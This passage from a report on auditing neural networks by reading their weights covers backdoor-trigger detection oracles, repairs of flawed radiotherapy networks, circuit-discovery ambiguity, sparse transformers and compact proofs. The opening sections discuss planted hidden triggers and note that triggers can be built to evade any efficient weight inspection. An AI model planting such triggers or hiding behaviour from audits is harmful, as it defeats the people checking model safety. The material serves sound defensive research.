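Kabra and colleagues then trained an oracle to answer questions about oddities in weights, such as dead neurons, without showing it any model with a hidden trigger. In a test with one common type of trigger, the oracle scored a random model with the trigger as more suspicious than a random clean one 93% of the time. This fell to 81% when the test included triggers designed to leave fainter traces. Simple statistical detectors did as well as the oracle or slightly better on the type of trigger they suited, but some did no better than chance on other types.

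The oracle raised many false alarms. At the setting that caught 94% of the models with a trigger, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If 10 models in 1,000 had a trigger, it would flag about nine of those and 198 clean models. It also doesn't identify the trigger, so an auditor would still have to investigate more than 200 models.

### Reading and repairing radiotherapy networks

The most precise readings of trained networks come from Nusrat and Nusrat, whose networks decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should check. Claude Opus 5.5 had the weights and the written protocol the networks were supposed to follow, but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 15 that ignored a rule or applied it with the wrong threshold. The other three had hidden triggers, and it found only one of them.

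In three of the networks, the flaw affected requests for a spinal cord dose lower than anyone could achieve. The protocol sends every such request to a physicist, but these networks did so only when the requested dose was more than about 3 gray too low. Opus 5.5 found this threshold from individual neurons. With the networks' scaling, a neuron with weight w on the lowest achievable dose, weight −w on the requested dose, and a constant b switches on when the shortfall exceeds −10b/w gray. For example, a weight of 2 and a constant of −0.5 give a threshold of 2.5 gray.

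Opus 5.5 then repaired each of the 16 flaws it had found, usually by changing about three of the 433 weights. Fourteen of the repairs introduced no new errors in the main test. Random edits of the same number and size left an average error of 51% on the affected requests, which is good evidence that Opus 5.5 had located the faults. Some repairs used weights so large that they failed in the less precise arithmetic that computers often use to run networks quickly. Most of those networks then stopped sending any requests to a physicist.

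An auditor may not need a language model to find flaws like these. When a network ignores a rule, its weights on the inputs for that rule stay small, and a simple statistic based on this found all the ignored rules. A second statistic found the three shifted thresholds, though the researchers already knew the types of flaw when they chose both statistics. Running the networks on requests with known answers exposed every flaw, including the triggers, in less than a second. Liu and Yang's auditor also found planted relationships just as well without the weights. Reading the weights was more useful for repairs, since it showed what to change.

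Reading the weights also can't prove that a network is safe. Nusrat and Nusrat note that someone can build a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal.

### How far circuit methods reach in large models

Researchers can now identify parts of very large models but are much less able to explain how those parts produce a decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field moved from single neurons in image networks to small circuits in language models. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights. But a list of features covers only the second step of a structural reading, because it shows what parts of a model represent, not how the model uses them. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of them may widen as models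 grow.

Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 goes further, describing two paths through the model and how they combine. But it only partly explains one short prompt, whereas the formula from Nanda and colleagues covers all 12,769 sums their network can receive. To find a comparable rule for a language model that reads loan letters, an auditor would have to explain the model's response to many letters and find what the explanations had in common. More than one circuit might fit the evidence for each letter.

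Finding the cause of one particular fault can be easier. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million weights, better at mathematics without training it. This time Astra could use Python and run the model a limited number of times. Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, traced this to a pattern that two layers add to the activations, and removed the pattern by editing 0.016% of the weights. Correct answers on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

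Both changes suggest that Astra had found a real cause of the repetition. It didn't need to know how the model does mathematics, and it couldn't meaningfully improve another small model that rarely got stuck. Barry (2026) showed in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that a standard optimisation method could choose the edit in a few minutes, compared with about eight hours for Astra, and change only an eighth as many weights.

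Finding circuits in large models also takes a lot of repetitive work. A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, far more than people can inspect. Goworek and colleagues think AI agents could do much of this work even if they are no better at it than people. Agents that can run code might also manage the long calculations that Astra and Opus 5.5 had to attempt without it. However, the institute gave its agents Python only for networks that language models had written, not for trained ones.

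## Checking a rule read from the inside

Someone can see every component of a system and still misunderstand how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, and compared the results with the chip's known design.

### What the methods missed in a chip

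Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulation of it to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record or disable any transistor. They studied the chip as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

In one test, researchers disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time to see how each affected three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest affected only one or two games. The transistors make up simple units such as adders, which aren't specific to any game, but someone who didn't know the design might have concluded that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

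Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Another method tested whether activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another. It revealed some real connections, but it missed an obvious one and indicated a link between two parts that work independently.

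The methods picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of them revealed that the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, or how its transistors form the units that do this.

The test was harsh in one respect, because starting a game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that they would have learned more by disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Nanda and colleagues had that advantage because their network only did addition. An auditor of a language model usually doesn't have it, since even a short answer to a loan letter draws on grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge.

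### Two readings of one screener

Even a careful reader who studies a single task may find more than one circuit that explains it. Suppose that three of the loan screener's fifty neurons matter. They are ReLU neurons, so each outputs zero when its total is negative:

- Neuron A computes 2 × income + record + guarantor − 2.
- Neuron B computes income + record − 1.
- Neuron C computes income + guarantor − 1.

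The network approves an applicant if the three outputs add up to more than zero. All three are zero for anyone without an income. The table shows the outputs for everyone else.

| Besides an income, the applicant has | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean record only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

One reader switches off neurons B and C, finds that A alone gets the verdict right on every form, and concludes that the network adds up points. Another switches off A, finds that B and C together also get every verdict right, and concludes that the network checks two separate routes to approval. Five of the seven ways to keep at least one of the three neurons reproduce all the verdicts.

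The readers may also disagree about what a single neuron represents. A's output could be the number of points above the pass mark or a yes/no signal for "creditworthy" whose exact size doesn't matter, and the verdicts fit both interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem systematically, according to Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, which turn yes/no inputs into a yes/no output, and searched exhaustively for explanations that met the usual standards. They searched in two directions:

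- They looked for circuits that reproduced the network's outputs, then for algorithms that could describe each circuit. They found several circuits that made no errors, and several interpretations of each one.
- They began with possible algorithms and looked for parts of the network that could be carrying them out. Several different algorithms passed the causal test.

The causal test, called an interchange intervention, copies an internal value from one run of the network into another and checks whether the algorithm predicts the new output. Passing this test is stronger evidence than matching outputs, but in these networks more than one algorithm passed. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

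Moore found that different mechanisms in a sealed machine can produce the same behaviour, and white-box access doesn't remove this problem. A reader can rule out mechanisms that the weights don't contain, but the weights may contain more than one mechanism that could produce the behaviour.

### Why circuit searches take shortcuts

An exhaustive search is possible only in tiny networks. The screener's fifty neurons have 2^50 subsets, about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer testing a million per second would need about 36 years. The largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied has 80,581 connections between its components, so the number of possible circuits has 24,258 digits.

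A cleverer search could skip most of these, but researchers have proved that basic versions of the search are infeasible for standard neural networks in the worst case, even if an approximate answer would do. A particular network may still have a structure that makes its circuit easier to find, as the network that adds on a circle did, but no known or likely method is guaranteed to find the right circuit in every network.

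Researchers therefore rely on heuristics, shortcuts that often work but have no guarantee of working. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) note in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that these shortcuts raise concerns despite progress in designing and testing them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for automated searches with provable guarantees.

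A common shortcut is to try removing parts one at a time and keep only those whose removal changes the output. In the screener, a program that starts with A can remove it but then has to keep B and C, while a program that starts with B can remove B and then C, leaving only A. The explanation of the network therefore depends on the order of the search.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in larger models. They gave five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a simple copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the sixth word.

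The researchers varied only how common the words were. They used four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth set that mixed the bands. For each set they drew new words three times and ran the search on each draw, which produced 75 circuits across the five models. The search removed a connection if replacing its signal with one from a scrambled prompt hardly changed the output.

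The circuits looked different for rare and common words. In the largest model, two circuits for different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, meaning that 37% of the connections in either circuit were in both. In four of the five models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. A reader who compared only the diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

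Three results count against that conclusion:

- Repeated searches with words from the same band gave circuits that differed almost as much. In the largest model, their average index was 0.39.
- Connections that appeared for only one band helped with all of them. When the researchers added these to the connections common to all five sets, the largest model's accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others.
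- In the four larger models, the researchers replaced the internal state at the last word with the state from another prompt. The model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts used equally common words.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer, depending on the first token. They confirmed in six of these models that the two rules depended on different components. In those models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped much less than circuits from repeated searches on the same rule (0.21 compared with 0.79), and the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

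Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore describe many circuits but one mechanism. Many of the circuits share components that copy text by a known method. Some of these components keep track of which word came before each word, and others use this to find the earlier occurrence of the current sequence and copy what came next. The models seem to have more connections than they need for this, so small differences between prompts can determine which connections the search keeps.

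There is good evidence that these models handle rare and common words in much the same way, but the circuits found with each weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, while circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, which tested whether a verb agreed with its subject, the pattern was reversed in four of the five models.

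"One mechanism" is also a slightly stronger claim than the tests support, because they didn't show whether a model contains several independent mechanisms that do the same job. The screener's two circuits belong to one network and give the same verdicts, but one adds up points and the other checks two routes. Different circuits may or may not share a mechanism, so a reader has to test whether they do.

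### Whether one account is enough

One reply is that nobody needs a unique account, because if two readings predict the same result for every change people might make, choosing between them has no practical consequences. This is much like Anderson's view of theories of mental imagery, and it seems reasonable as long as someone has checked that the predictions are the same.

The screener's two readings fail that check. Suppose the owner has read only the circuit that consists of A. This reading describes A accurately and reproduces every verdict. The bank then stops accepting guarantors, so the owner sets A's weight for the guarantor to zero and expects the network to refuse every form that lists an income, a guarantor and a missed payment. But C still responds to the guarantor, so the edit changes no verdicts and the network still approves all 131,072 of these forms.

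Jonas and Kording mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's argument that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. By this standard, which would have exposed the mistake, an owner who knows only about A doesn't yet understand the screener.

Another reply is that stricter criteria would leave fewer readings. For example, we could require a circuit to be both sufficient, meaning that it works when the rest of the network is switched off, and necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears when only the circuit is switched off. Only the set of all three neurons passes. A alone fails, as does the pair B and C, because the network still works when either is switched off.

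However, readers also want a circuit to be minimal, with no part that could be removed without changing the result, and the set of all three isn't. Sensible criteria can therefore conflict. They may also fail to identify a single circuit. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined one set of definitions under which a circuit should match the model's performance, leave out nothing relevant and include nothing unnecessary. They found that a circuit can meet all three criteria while containing a smaller circuit that also meets them.

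Stricter criteria still rule out many bad readings, but the most informative test is usually one where the remaining readings predict different results.

### Predicting failures on new inputs

The agents' Python translations of the Breakout network matched its moves in every state tested, but that mainly checks whether the programs describe its behaviour. An explanation of the mechanism should also predict what happens when the network is changed, or on inputs that weren't used to form the explanation.

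Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made such a prediction about a small language model trained on Python code. Python programmers write lists in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. The researchers found that the model decides how many to write in three steps:

1. It detects every opening bracket.
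2. It averages this signal over all the text so far.
3. It writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold, and one if it isn't.

This method should fail in predictable ways. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But after twenty tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the model should write only one closing bracket. If a two-token comment containing an unmatched opening bracket comes before the ten-token simple list, the average rises to 2/12, or 0.17, and the model should write two closing brackets instead of one.

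The real model made both mistakes. Similarly capable models with ordinary training also failed on long lists, so the weakness wasn't unique to the model the researchers had read.

This is strong evidence for the reading, because it led the researchers to failures they might not have thought to look for. Each of the three circuits they examined closely took about a day of a researcher's work, and they chose circuits that looked simple. Predictions about large language models are much harder to get right. In the CHIVE experiments, for instance, access to internal states didn't improve predictions of which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

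The result of an intervention can also depend on whether researchers set a component's output to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. In the copying study, connections found for one band helped slightly more with that band than with others when the researchers used values from scrambled prompts. The difference vanished when they used zeros, but using zeros damaged the three largest models so badly that little performance was left to compare.

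Gao and colleagues held the disabled components at their averages, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test. They think full confidence would require a version of causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's value with its value on other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if A is only a yes/no signal, changing its output from 2 to 1 should have no effect anywhere in the network.

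### Training networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues could read the bracket circuit because they had trained the model to be readable. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

Across 20 simple coding tasks, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. One of the sparse model's circuits determines whether a piece of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark, and it has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text.

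Unlike either reading of the screener, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary. The researchers found that the circuits worked with the rest of the model disabled, and that performance dropped sharply with only the circuits disabled.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be interpreted on their own, far more than in ordinary models. But a weight can be part of several circuits and contribute differently to each, so a list of explained weights isn't yet a decision rule.

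The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the most capable models, and they haven't managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The more complicated circuits in these models also contain components that do several jobs.

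The approach is therefore most useful to someone who can choose the model. A bank could train a sparse screener, but an auditor usually has to examine the model the bank already has. To help with existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate the internal states of one into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

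### Proving a bound from an explanation

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those that researchers haven't tried in experiments, and an explanation of how a network works can make the proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 small transformers. Each received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

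The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it.

Without an explanation of how a network works, the only way to prove its accuracy is to run it on every sequence. This network's structure allows a shortcut because its attention takes a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer when the smaller numbers are all alike, it will also give the right answer when they are mixed. For the sequence 50, 12, 7, 30, a proof can use simpler sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30. The same simpler sequences also cover many others.

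Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace parts of the network with approximations. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst possible effect on the answer. The table shows the average results.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
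| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for parts that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee can also be used to grade an explanation. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantees were stronger for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, however it was produced. An explanation that leaves out something important will give a weak guarantee or require a long proof.

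A bound on average accuracy doesn't rule out rare exceptions. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the network could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 sequences, including ones that contain a hidden trigger. The proof is also about the network's outputs, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

Larger networks are also harder to check, because small unexplained effects add up. In these transformers, a proof guaranteed almost nothing when the researchers simplified each of the matrices that produce the attention pattern and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way. The possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, even though the main part of the pattern was about 620 times as large as the next part, so leaving out the rest should hardly matter. These transformers had only one layer, and such errors can grow across the many layers of a language model.

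None of this is necessary for the loan screener, since a computer can quickly check all 1,048,576 forms. Proofs from explanations would be most valuable for a model that reads letters, because nobody can run it on every possible letter. But nobody has produced such a proof for a model of that size.

### What a convincing reading must supply

Someone who presents a circuit as a system's decision rule should provide:

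- A statement of the inputs and decisions that the circuit covers. A circuit for closing quotation marks in Python may do something else in ordinary prose.
- The circuit's accuracy when only its own connections are active. Many studies keep every connection that leaves the chosen components. In the copying study, this raised the apparent accuracy of the connections common to all five sets by 22 to 85 percentage points.
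- The network's accuracy when only the circuit is disabled. If the network still works, it has another way of reaching its decisions.
- Results from repeated searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three, or five for models with a billion weights or more, and advise keeping the connections that most of the searches find. Their own 75 searches took about 736 hours of computing on graphics processors, so this can be expensive.
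- Predictions about new inputs and changes to the network, written down before anyone tests them. At least one should differ from what a rival reading predicts.
- The results of the same method on a system whose rule is known, including cases where two rules really do differ.
- An estimate of how much of the network's behaviour the reading leaves unexplained, and of the worst effect that the unexplained part could have.
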